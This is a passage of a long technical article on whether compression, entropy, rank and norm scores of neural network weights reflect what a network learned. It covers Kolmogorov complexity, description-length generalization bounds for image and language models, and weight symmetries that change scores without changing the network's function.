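# Do compression and complexity scores on neural network weights measure what the network learned?

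## What a simplicity score on weights is meant to measure

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. A weight score is a number that researchers compute from that list and treat as a measure of how simple or complex the network is. Researchers are interested in these scores because trained weights often have a shorter description than the random weights the network started from. Many take this as a sign that the network found a simple rule in its data and did not just memorize the examples.

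In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of the shortest program that would print a model's weights. They did this for 100 trained image models from a public library, each with up to 100 million parameters, and for an untrained copy of each model with its random starting weights. On the leading binary digit of the weights, the median trained model scored 89% of its untrained copy. By this estimate, training had made the weights more compressible.

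These scores don't yet show that the models learned something simple, because the size of the drop after training depends heavily on a confound, meaning something other than the property of interest that moves the score. Here the confound is the cutoff for extreme weights. The researchers cut off the most extreme weights at the 99.9th percentile before scoring, and under this default setting training accounts for an 11-point drop. Without any retraining, the median fell to 78% when they moved the cutoff to the 99.99th percentile, and to 35% when they removed it, which is 54 points below the default result. The trained models still score below the random ones at the median in all three settings, so the drop is probably real.

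### Networks, training and memorization

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear step (for instance, replacing negative values with zero) and passes the result on. Together the matrices determine a function from inputs to outputs, such as from images to labels. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them all slightly, many thousands of times, to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the network's error on a set of examples. A network generalizes if it also does well on examples that the researchers held back from training.

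The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, so a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it back up. Weight decay often helps generalization, but it also changes the weights directly, so it often comes up in arguments about weight scores.

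A network can reach low training loss by memorizing or by learning a rule, and modular addition separates the two clearly. In modular addition, you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus, so with modulus 113, 100 plus 20 gives 7. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on 20% of the 12,769 possible sums for that modulus. To memorize them, a network needs the equivalent of a table with about 2,550 answers at just under 7 bits each, or a little over two kilobytes. The rule fits in one line of code and also gives the right answers for the other 80%.

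Networks in this setting tend to do both, one after the other. They quickly fit the training sums but fail on the rest, and test accuracy climbs to 100% only much later. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and named it grokking. DeMoss and colleagues saw it in every network they trained with weight decay or a stronger pressure toward simplicity, and in none they trained without either.

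Grokking has become a common test for these scores because a single training run produces first a memorizing network and later a generalizing one, with the same architecture and the same perfect training accuracy. A score that measures simplicity should differ between the two. But the generalizing network has also had many more steps of weight decay, so a score that depends only on the size of the weights might differ too.

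### Description length, entropy and rounding

Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) introduces it with two strings, 00101101 and 01010101. Eight fair coin flips are equally likely to produce either one, but the second is "01" repeated four times, and a long repeating string has a far shorter program than a patternless one of the same length. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the languages. For short strings, that constant can be larger than the difference in complexity between them.

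The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. This is because some short programs run forever, and no method can always identify them in advance. Upper bounds are easy to get, since a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, and their combined length is therefore at least the Kolmogorov complexity. Better compressors give tighter bounds, but no compressor can show that no shorter description exists.

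This one-sidedness matters for networks because "random" starting weights normally come from a pseudo-random generator, so a short program plus a seed number reproduces them exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of an untrained network is therefore tiny, and training can hardly lower it. Gzip and similar tools cannot recover the seed, so they treat the starting weights as noise. A reported drop in complexity during training reflects regularity that a particular estimator can detect.

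Entropy is the average number of bits per symbol needed to code symbols drawn from a given distribution. Four equally common symbols need two bits each, but if one of them makes up nearly the whole message, the average drops toward zero. The entropy of individual weights depends only on how often each value occurs, so shuffling the weights doesn't change it. A short program that generates the weights can also use patterns in their order.

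Counting how often values occur requires values that repeat, and full-precision weights rarely repeat. Most scoring methods therefore begin with quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a finite set of values. An 8-bit grid has 256 values, and the distance between neighbouring values is the bin width. Researchers apply clipping, the cutoff from the opening example, before they set the grid. Without clipping, the grid must run from the smallest weight to the largest, so one outlier widens every bin and most of the weights fall into a few bins near the middle.

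Four families of score build on these ideas:

- Compressed size is the length of the weight file after a standard compressor such as gzip or bzip2 has processed it, usually with quantization first. When DeMoss and colleagues skipped the rounding and ran bzip2 on the raw weights, the size barely moved during training, because leftover random digits dominated the file.
- Algorithmic-complexity estimates cut the weights, as binary digits, into small blocks and add up values from a table that records how often tiny programs produce each pattern. The 100-model comparison used a score of this kind.
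- Effective rank is the number of directions that a weight matrix uses appreciably. A large matrix of low effective rank is close to a combination of a few simple patterns.
- Sparsity scores measure how far a matrix is concentrated in few entries, on the idea that a network with few important connections is simpler.

### Three things a score might describe

These scores all take weights as input, but people use them to support claims about three different things: the weights as a string of numbers, the function the weights compute, and the information the weights hold about the training data.

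Rescaling a network's weights can change how well they compress without changing the function the network computes. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) gives a toy example with two 2-by-2 matrices that a network applies one after the other. Their eight entries take six distinct values, with an entropy of 2.5 bits per value. Rescaling the columns of one matrix and compensating in the rows of the other turns every entry into 1 or 2. The entropy falls to 1 bit per value, but the product of the matrices stays exactly the same, so the network's outputs don't change.

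Complicated weights can also compute a very simple function. If you set the last layer of a large network to zero, the network gives the same output for every input, even though its earlier layers may hold millions of patternless numbers. Functional simplicity means the simplicity of the input-output behaviour, however the weights encode it. It is usually what people want to know about when they ask whether a network learned modular addition or a table of sums. For a given architecture, a short weight string limits how complicated the function can be, but a network with a long weight string can compute either a simple or a complicated function.

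The compressed length of a weight string also differs from the amount of information it holds about the data. An untrained network's weights hold no information about the data, yet no ordinary compressor can shorten them. Some of that initial noise survives training. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) reports that, across several architectures, the signs of trained weights look statistically close to coin flips and mostly keep their random initial values, whereas the magnitudes compress much better. Part of the length of a trained weight string therefore comes from the random initialization and has little to do with the task. Memorization, in contrast, adds information about the data. A network that has stored a few thousand arbitrary labels must hold at least as much information about its training set as those labels contain.

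### The claim: learning as compression

The idea that good networks are simple goes back to around 1990, and early researchers applied it to different things. In *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990) applied it to the function a network computes. They argued that random information contaminates the network during learning, which makes this function more complex and so harms generalization. They concluded that averaging several independently trained networks almost always lowers the expected complexity.

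In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp wrote that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs of the training cases. They started from the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of its errors' description. In this framework, a sender who has the right answers transmits the weights and then the corrections to a receiver who has only the inputs. If both agree to code the weights with a fixed bell curve centred on zero, the description length of the weights is, up to a constant, proportional to the sum of their squares, and minimizing the total is ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp called this a "crude" version of the principle because it fixes the widths of the bell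 curves for the weights and the errors in advance. They also considered it a serious weakness to code every weight to the same precision, even where a rough value would do. Their own method adds noise to the weights and measures each weight's description length by how far training has moved its distribution from the agreed starting distribution, so a weight that can stay imprecise without hurting predictions adds very little to the total.

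Hinton and van Camp tested the penalty on one small problem, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 105 training cases with a network of 521 weights. On a scale where guessing the average scores 1.0, the error was 0.286, against 0.967 with no penalty and 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay. That is a small gain over weight decay on a single dataset, and they call the results preliminary. In this founding experiment, the solution with the lowest total description length was also not the useful network, because it had learned nothing beyond the average answer. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing weights, and they avoided the solution by phasing in the penalty.

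Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) applied Kolmogorov complexity to the weight string itself. His method searches through short programs that print weights and tests each resulting network on the training examples, instead of adjusting weights step by step. Piepenbrock and Brugman re-implemented it for a toy task, counting how many of 100 binary inputs are on, given only three examples. The correct solution sets all 100 weights to 1. Gradient training struggles because only weights whose inputs are on receive any correction. The search found a program of four numbers, in effect "output 1, then repeat", whose weights solve the task for every possible input. Schmidhuber wrote that the approach was feasible only for certain toy problems.

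Both of these methods impose simplicity and then check whether the network generalizes. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) takes the same approach, with networks small enough to be proved accurate. The modern claim is instead that ordinary training compresses the weights without any search for short descriptions, so a score taken afterwards is evidence of learning. The older experiments do not test this claim. Even if every network with a short description generalized, a fall in some score during ordinary training could have other causes.

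Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, state the modern version of the claim, that training reduces the algorithmic complexity of the weights by aligning them with regularities in the data. They trace it through minimum description length and Schmidhuber to a 2023 talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who in their account described gradient training as an implicit search for compressed programs. Their evidence comes from networks with two-valued weights that classify handwritten digits. In a mid-sized network, a block-based complexity estimate correlated with training loss at 0.90 to 0.92. In a control with random inputs and random labels, where memorization is the only way to lower the loss, the correlation was 0.72 to 0.77. They read the difference as support for the claim. But the score still fell along with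 the loss in the control, where there was no rule to learn, so a falling score alone cannot show that a network found one.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues call the hypothesis "widely accepted", and an earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026), also finds lower complexity at the end of training than at the random start. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a suitably calibrated penalty on the weight norm approaches optimal compression as tasks grow infinitely complex. But the evidence concerns different objects. The background evidence that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues cite includes work on how compactly a network represents its inputs, on a bias toward simple functions, and on small sub-networks that perform as well as the whole. Any of these findings could hold without the full weight string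 becoming more compressible.

### Suspected confounds

Several things could move a weight score while the simplicity of the learned function stays put:

- Weight decay makes the numbers smaller, and on a fixed rounding grid smaller numbers occupy fewer values.
- Bin width and clipping change the rounded weights, as the drop from 89% to 35% illustrates.
- Block-based estimates depend on which weights sit next to each other. One alternative layout of the same weights raised the ratio for a standard image model, ResNet-18, by up to 12.5 points in tests by Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, though most other layouts made little difference.
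- Many weight settings compute the same function or nearly the same one. Koike-Akino saved only about 14 kilobytes on a language model of roughly 208 megabytes with rewrites that left every sampled output identical, but cut a larger model's compressed size by 23.4% once small changes in behaviour were acceptable.
- Noise from the random start can hide structure that training added.
- Training may compress weights whatever the task. In *Invariance before structure* (2026), a measure of parameter-space compression rose by 0.177 over training, and networks with the true target gained only 0.09 to 0.10 more than matched controls.

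## What theory proves about short weight descriptions and simple functions

A low weight score is evidence about what a network learned only if short descriptions of weights correspond to simple functions. One direction of this correspondence is a theorem with a short proof.

Fix an architecture. Let w be a setting of its weights, f the function those weights compute, and K the Kolmogorov complexity. Take the shortest program that prints w and attach a routine that loads the weights into the architecture, reads an input and returns the network's output. The result is a program for f. The routine has the same length c whatever the weights are, so

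K(f) ≤ K(w) + c.

K(w), and therefore K(f), is at most the size of the compressed weight file plus a constant that covers the code for the architecture and the decompressor. A short enough file therefore proves that the function is simple. The constant can dominate the bound for a tiny network, but it hardly matters for one with millions of weights.

### Why a simple function can have complicated weights

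The reverse inequality can fail by millions of bits, as it does for the network with a zero last layer. Suppose its earlier layers hold a million 8-bit weights, with all 8 million bits set by coin flips. There are fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million strings of n bits can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The weights therefore almost certainly have no description much shorter than 8 million bits, yet the function is "always output zero", which takes a few bytes to write down.

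If the weights come from a seeded generator instead, K(w) is also tiny, but gzip still returns a file of about a megabyte. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that K(w) is small for untrained networks. So there can be a gap between the complexity of the function and K(w), and another between K(w) and the compressed size. Either gap can be as large as the whole file.

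A weaker converse holds when the inputs and weights both come from finite sets, as they do on a real computer: every simple function f that the architecture can compute has at least one simple weight setting. A short program can go through every possible weight setting in order, compare each network with f on every input, and print the first setting that matches. The search would take impractically long, but run time doesn't count toward Kolmogorov complexity, so the printed setting has a complexity of at most K(f) plus a constant. However, very many weight settings compute the same function, including many that differ only by rescaling, and this argument doesn't show that training picks a simple one.

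### The smallest weights and the shortest program

A sharper result about the best possible weights concerns their norm. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers again and again over a growing memory and can therefore run any program. Their weights lie on a grid with a fixed bin width and a fixed maximum. Add up the squares of the weights, the quantity that weight decay usually penalizes, and divide by the square of the bin width. Call the result N. The theorem is that the smallest N among all networks computing f approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows, in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1. (Other powers from 1 upward work equally well.)

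On this grid every non-zero weight is at least one bin width in size, so N is at least the number of non-zero weights. The theorem is essentially about how much information a network can hold in the positions of those weights. Its proof has two halves.

The first half turns a network into a program. We delete every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weight, since it does nothing useful. If k non-zero weights remain, at most about k neurons remain, so each weight matrix has at most about k rows and k columns. For each row, we record the number of non-zero entries and the column of each one. The row counts take few bits, each column number takes about log₂ k bits, and the values take a number of bits proportional to N. The total is at most N log₂ N plus a term proportional to N, and a fixed simulator turns this list into a program for f. Therefore, no network for f can have an N much below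 K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The second half turns a program into a network by storing the program's n bits in a square matrix containing only zeros and weights of one bin width. The matrix has about n / (log₂ n)² rows and about n / log₂ n non-zero entries. There are at least 2^n ways to place that many entries, so each n-bit string can have its own pattern. A small circuit with a row counter and a column counter reads the matrix one cell at a time, and a fixed set of further weights runs the recovered program. Both additions become negligible as n grows.

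The convergence is slow. At the matrix size Musat uses, a million-bit program takes about 375,000 non-zero weights, whereas the limiting formula gives about 50,000.

The bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns a minimum over all networks of all sizes. For one trained network, only the first half of the proof applies, and it gives an upper bound on the complexity of the function. That bound is loose if most weights are non-zero. With 100 million non-zero weights, N log₂ N is at least 2.6 billion bits, more than three times the size of a plain 8-bit weight file. A large norm doesn't prove that the function is complex, because a much smaller network might compute the same function. The theorem also depends on the fixed grid, because without it a network could shrink its weights indefinitely and compensate elsewhere.

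Musat states that the main results cover only global optima, not training dynamics. Even at the global optimum, the claim that weight decay compresses optimally requires a penalty strength that grows with the logarithm of the best achievable code length, and nobody knows that length before solving the task.

Musat has partial negative results on whether random networks with small weights behave like random short programs. If they did, a preference for small weights would be a preference for simple functions in general. The results concern networks whose weights are drawn independently, as the network grows. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost every network never produces any output. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still give a sensible distribution over programs.

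The closest result for ordinary networks, which don't loop, is in Jacot's *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2025). It covers residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, and it replaces program length with circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to approximate the function. Program length and circuit size differ most for functions with a short program that runs for a long time.

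Instead of the plain norm, the simpler version of Jacot's measure, R, multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output responds to it and adds up the products. A heuristic argument shows that you can delete all but about R²/ε² connections and change the output by no more than ε. A more complicated version of R makes this rigorous, and a small network left after pruning converts into a small circuit. Another construction turns circuits into residual networks. The bounds for the two conversions don't match, so minimizing R guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most the square of the optimum, which could mean a million gates where 1,000 would do.

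This measure does handle the zero-last-layer example. The output doesn't depend on the early weights, so R is zero however random they are. But you can't compute the score from the weight file alone, since you also have to know how the network responds to inputs. Jacot leaves it to future work to prove that gradient descent finds networks with a small value of such a measure.

### From a short description to a guarantee on new data

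The Occam bound also connects compression to generalization without relying on Kolmogorov complexity. It limits how far a network's error on new examples can exceed its error on the training examples.

For a single network chosen before anyone looks at the data, the chance that the training error on n independent examples understates the true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. In practice the data determine the network, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once. To get this, fix a code for networks in advance, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. In any such code, the sum of 2^(−L) over all codewords is at most 1, where L is a codeword's length in bits. Now allow each network a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L). All the failure probabilities together add up to at most δ. Solving for t gives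 the form that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state for an error rate between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, with 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), L ln 2 is 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Their sum divided by 120,000 is 0.0578, and the square root of that, 0.24, is the largest gap the bound allows between training error and true error. If the network gets 2% of the training examples wrong, its true error is at most 26%. Almost all of the gap comes from the code length, so the confidence level barely matters. Halving the gap takes a quarter of the bits or four times the data. Above about 173,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes, the gap exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

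The guarantee requires that the examples be independent draws from the same distribution as the new data, and that the code be chosen without looking at the training set. It applies to the network that comes out of the decoder, which after lossy compression is different from the original. An effective rank or a sparsity score therefore doesn't give a bound until someone turns it into a code that a receiver could decode.

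### Bounds for real networks

According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Arora and colleagues obtained computable bounds in 2018 by measuring how well a network's layers tolerate perturbations and relating this to the network's description length, but the bounds were still vacuous on standard image tasks. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) instead compressed networks with existing software and measured the resulting size. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network with 431,000 weights, on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, then removed all but 1.5% of the weights and rounded the rest to 16 values. This gave an effective size of 6.23 kilobytes and a guaranteed error of at most 46%, compared with 90% for guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, a network with an effective size of 350 kilobytes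 had a guaranteed error of at most 96.5%. That is barely better than guessing, but no earlier bound for a realistic network had achieved it.

These effective sizes are smaller when weights can be specified imprecisely, an idea Hinton and van Camp's method already used. The local learning coefficient (LLC) builds on the same idea. It measures how fast the set of nearly equivalent weights shrinks as the allowed error decreases, and a separate theorem relates it to description length.

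Zhou and colleagues also proved a partial converse. A training procedure that overfits must on average produce networks with high entropy, because those networks distinguish training examples from new ones and so must store something about the training examples. In an experiment, they trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced varying shares of the labels with random ones. Every network, even the one trained on entirely random labels, could lose half its weights with essentially no loss of training accuracy. A difference appeared only under heavier pruning, when the networks trained on more random labels began to fail sooner.

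Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, changed how the network trains so that it would compress better. They started from random weights, chose a random set of directions, and let training adjust only the distance moved along each one. A seed reproduces the starting weights and the directions, so the description needs to contain only the short list of distances. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the size fell from 6.23 to 0.38 kilobytes and the bound on error from 46% to 11.6%. Gzip could not have found these descriptions in the finished weight file, which still looks like noise. When they shuffled the labels, the bounds rose to 100%, as they should. They say their results show that compressible models generalize, but they "make no claims about the reverse direction".

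Language models had to be compressed even further, because words in a text aren't independent, so only whole documents could count as examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) combined random directions with low-rank updates (LoRA) on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. This method, SubLoRA, gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. The bounds apply to the average number of bits the model needs per token of text, where lower is better.

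| How the model was trained | Measured on held-out text | Guaranteed bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SubLoRA | 10.53 | 12.12 |
| Low-rank updates only | 11.21 | 13.09 |
| Random directions only | 13.85 | 14.59 |
| Ordinary training | 4.35 | 70.76 |
| Random guessing | – | 15.62 |

The ordinary model performs far better than the others but has by far the worst bound. The model with the best bound often writes ungrammatical text. So a bad bound is no evidence against a network, and a network with a good bound may be too poor to be useful.

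Later work has narrowed this gap. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token as an example. Having far more examples allows milder compression, so the bounds hold for a GPT-2 model that writes coherent text. Finzi and colleagues extended the bounds to models with billions of weights by also accounting for how much the loss varies between tokens. They used Pythia models with about 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a given computing budget, and rounded the weights to 4 bits.

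Qiu and colleagues get the tightest bounds for models trained in this way by encoding the training process instead of the final weights. A student model generates candidate training data from a shared random seed, a teacher model picks which candidates the student trains on, and the code records only the picks. A pick takes almost no bits to record where the student and teacher already agree. The length of the code therefore depends on what the student had to learn, not directly on its number of weights, and comes to roughly one bit per weight. The resulting bound is tighter than the one 4-bit rounding would give even if the rounding lost no accuracy. But the code describes the student, not the teacher. It also only grows during training, so if a network memorized first and found a simple rule later, its code would still include all the bits recorded while it was memorizing.

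For fine-tuning, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained strong guarantees by encoding only the change to the weights (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). They started from a 4-billion-parameter model and rewarded answers that software could check, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They transferred the gains to a student model with very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 percentage points above the starting model's and within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. These guarantees certify that the update generalizes to new tasks from the same distribution. They do not limit the complexity of the starting model, which was fixed before the fine-tuning data came in.

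### Certifying one network and comparing two

All of these results start from a short description of one network and draw a conclusion about that network. Weight scores, however, are usually used to show that one network is simpler than another, or simpler than it was earlier in training. Compressed sizes alone can't show this, because each is only roughly an upper bound on a network's complexity. If network A compresses to 10,000 bits and network B to 20,000, B might still have a 500-bit description that the compressor missed.

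The order of two networks ranked by compressed size can easily flip. A network compressed to 2 kilobytes would have looked simpler than LeNet-5 in 2018 but more complex in 2022, although only the method of training and compressing LeNet-5 had changed.

Results also differ on whether larger models are more complex. In 2022, the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues were better for image networks with fewer weights, even though larger ones tend to generalize better. For language models in 2023, bounds on bits per token were slightly better for the larger models, while bounds on classification error were better for the smaller ones. Finzi and colleagues estimated the size of the same Pythia models in two ways. Rounding each weight to a fixed number of bits gives a size proportional to the number of weights. An estimate from the training curve, which is less rigorous, grows only as about the square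 root of that number. The rounding estimate is lower for every model they tested, but they expect the training-curve estimate to be lower above around 20 to 30 billion weights.

Using the newest method, Qiu and colleagues find that larger models need fewer bits to reach the same loss. They warn that a weak compressor can make larger models look more complex when they are more compressible. Their own ranking could also change, because decoding a larger model uses more computation, and they think it plausible that the smaller models would also compress further if given more computation.

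The same problem affects comparisons between trained and untrained weights, such as the 89% median in the 100-model study. The estimator can't detect the seed that generated the random initial weights, so only experiments on how the estimator behaves can support using the ratio as evidence.

A network's compressed size can be validly compared with a lower bound, and memorization sometimes supplies one. Any code for 60,000 random labels in ten classes needs about 199,000 bits on average. The 0.38-kilobyte LeNet-5 takes about 3,000 bits, and its training error must be below its 11.6% bound, so a list correcting all its mistakes takes at most about 53,000 more. Given the images, the network and the corrections together reproduce every MNIST label in under 60,000 bits. This would almost never be possible if the labels were unrelated to the images, so the network must have found regularities in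 the data.

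## Different weights, same function

Comparing networks by their weights is also difficult because weights that produce the same outputs can get very different scores, as Koike-Akino's rescaled matrices did. A function-preserving transformation changes the weights but leaves every output of the network the same.

In the small network f(x) = V relu(Wx), relu replaces negative values with zero, W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix and V is the row (1, 1). The network adds the positive parts of its two inputs, so (3, 2) gives 5. Multiplying the first neuron's input weights by 100 and dividing its output weight by 100 changes W to the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and V to (0.01, 1). The input (3, 2) now produces hidden values of 300 and 2, and the output is still 0.01 × 300 + 2 = 5. Every other input also gives the same output as before, because relu(100z) = 100 relu(z).

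However, the norm of all the weights rises from 2 to about 100. The effective rank of W, which depends on how evenly its singular values are spread, falls from 2 to about 1.06. W now appears to use only one direction, which people would normally interpret as simplicity, but the function still depends equally on both inputs. A sparsity score with a cutoff of 0.05 would also count the 0.01 weight as zero, although without that weight the output would not depend on the first input at all.

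### When each transformation is exact

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known transformations for common network parts. Five of them matter most for weight scores.

**Rescaling a neuron.** The example above works for any positive factor and any activation that scales with its input, such as ReLU or leaky ReLU. If the neuron has a bias, it must be scaled by the same factor as the input weights. With tanh you can only flip signs, and with smooth activations such as GELU the rescaling isn't exact. Many recent language models use gated layers, which multiply a smooth activation by a second, linear signal. The weights that produce the linear signal can still be rescaled by any non-zero factor.

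**Scaling before a normalization layer.** A normalization layer divides its input by a measure of the input's size, so multiplying the preceding weights by a positive factor doesn't change its output. Batch normalization handles each neuron separately, so the factor can differ between neurons, but layer normalization needs the same factor for all of them. Everything that enters the normalization must scale together. If a skip connection adds an earlier signal that doesn't scale with the rest, the output can change. Even without one, the output is only approximately the same in practice, because software adds a small constant to the divisor for numerical stability.

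**Reordering neurons.** If the neurons in a hidden layer share the same activation function, you can reorder them without changing the network's function, as long as you reorder their input and output weights to match. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) extends this to the attention heads in transformers and to the coordinates of the embedding, the vector that represents each token.

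**Rotating a transformer's internal space.** RMS normalization divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which doesn't change when the vector is rotated. You can therefore rotate the vectors that pass between layers and undo the rotation in the weights that take them as input. The model's function stays exactly the same if you first multiply the normalization layer's per-coordinate scale factors into the next weights. The whole model must use the same rotation because of the skip connections.

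**Changing queries and keys together.** An attention head scores pairs of tokens by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. If you multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix A and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of A, every score stays the same. Any biases must change too (*Architecture Before the Formula*, 2026). Rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on a token's position, removes most of this freedom. According to *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026), the only rotations that still preserve the scores are separate ones within each pair. A 64-dimensional head then has 32 free rotation angles instead of 2,016. The value and output matrices of a head have a similar freedom, which rotary encoding doesn't affect.

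These statements assume exact arithmetic, and on a computer the outputs can differ in the last digits. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) reports that outputs stay the same to machine precision. It credits Wang and Wang with a complete list of function-preserving transformations for standard transformers, including those with rotary positions. For neural networks in general, *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) says it is an open question whether such transformations exist and how many there are. A score that stays the same under these five transformations could therefore still change under another.

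### How many bits the redundancy takes

A layer with 512 distinct hidden neurons has 512! possible orders. Specifying one of them takes log₂(512!), or about 3,875 bits, and these bits contain no information about the function. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the layer has 524,288 weights, which take about 4.2 million bits at 8 bits each, so the order accounts for less than 0.1% of the layer's bits.

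You can recover such bits by using the arbitrary choice to encode other data. If you send someone a deck of cards and they don't care about the order, you can use the order to send a 225-bit message. This is called bits-back coding, and the idea goes back to Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper.

He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, apply it to rotations. They used language models that had already gone through SliceGPT, a pruning method that deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices. SliceGPT also puts a matrix on each skip connection, which makes it possible to rotate different layers separately. The encoder works through the model one block at a time:

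1. It starts from a standard orientation of the weights, in which a chosen matrix W makes WᵀW diagonal.
2. It removes some bits that it has already written to the file and interprets them as a rotation.
3. It applies this rotation to W and writes the rotated weights to the file.

The decoder computes the rotation between the standard orientation and the rotated weights, using a few stored signs to resolve ambiguities. It then converts this rotation back into the bits that the encoder removed. For vectors of length D, each rotation saves the space of D(D − 1)/2 numbers.

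He and colleagues calculated that this should save about 10% in a model made only of transformer blocks. They measured a saving of 3–5% on OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights and on Llama-2 7B. The saving was smaller mainly because real models also have large embedding and output layers. For Llama-2 7B at the mildest pruning setting, the total reduction from the original size rose from 9.38% to 14.13%, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, rose from 6.86 to 6.98. Rounding causes small errors when the decoder recovers the rotations, so the file also includes corrections for the largest errors.

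An unpruned transformer has only the one shared rotation. Specifying this rotation at a width of 4,096 takes about 8.4 million independent numbers, roughly 0.1% of the number of weights in a 7-billion-weight model.

This fixed overhead is mostly harmless when comparing networks. Two networks with the same architecture waste nearly the same number of bits on neuron order and rotation, so subtracting those bits would rarely change which one looks simpler. Most scores also give different values to equivalent weight settings, as in the 2-by-2 example, which is a more serious problem.

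### Which scores survive which transformations

In the table below, "same" means the score cannot change, and "changes" means it generally does. BDM (Block Decomposition Method) is a block-based complexity estimate. The scaling column applies when a whole matrix is scaled by one factor, and the rotation column applies when the normalization factors are already folded into the weights.

| Score | Rescaling one neuron | Scaling before normalization | Reordering neurons | Rotating the internal space | Query-key change |
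| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm of all weights | changes | changes | same | same | changes |
| Entropy on a fixed grid | changes | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Entropy on a grid scaled to each matrix's range | changes | same | same | changes | changes |
| BDM on a grid scaled to each matrix's range | changes | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Effective rank of each matrix | changes | same | same | same | changes |
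| Share of weights below a fixed threshold | changes | changes | same | changes | changes |
| LLC (exact value) | same | same | same | same | same |

Every score except the LLC can change when neurons are rescaled, even though the network's function stays the same. Rotation can also change any score that depends on individual entries. For example, a suitable rotation turns a row with a single 1 and 511 zeros into a row of 512 nonzero entries, each with a magnitude of about 0.044, while the row's norm stays at 1.

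Some failures are easy to fix. An invertible A can change the effective rank of the query matrix, but it doesn't change the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix, so you can score the product instead. In models without rotary position embeddings, the attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through this product.

A smooth, invertible change to the weights leaves the LLC unchanged. The LLC depends only on how fast a volume of weights shrinks, and such a change multiplies all the small volumes near a given point by roughly the same factor. This is true of the exact LLC, but a severe rescaling can still disturb practical estimates, because they rely on random steps of a chosen size through weight space.

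### Sharp minima that generalize

The best-known version of this argument is about flatness. A trained network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, and at a sharp minimum if they raise it a lot. Weights at a flat minimum can be stored with less precision, which makes their description shorter, so many researchers expected networks at flat minima to generalize better.

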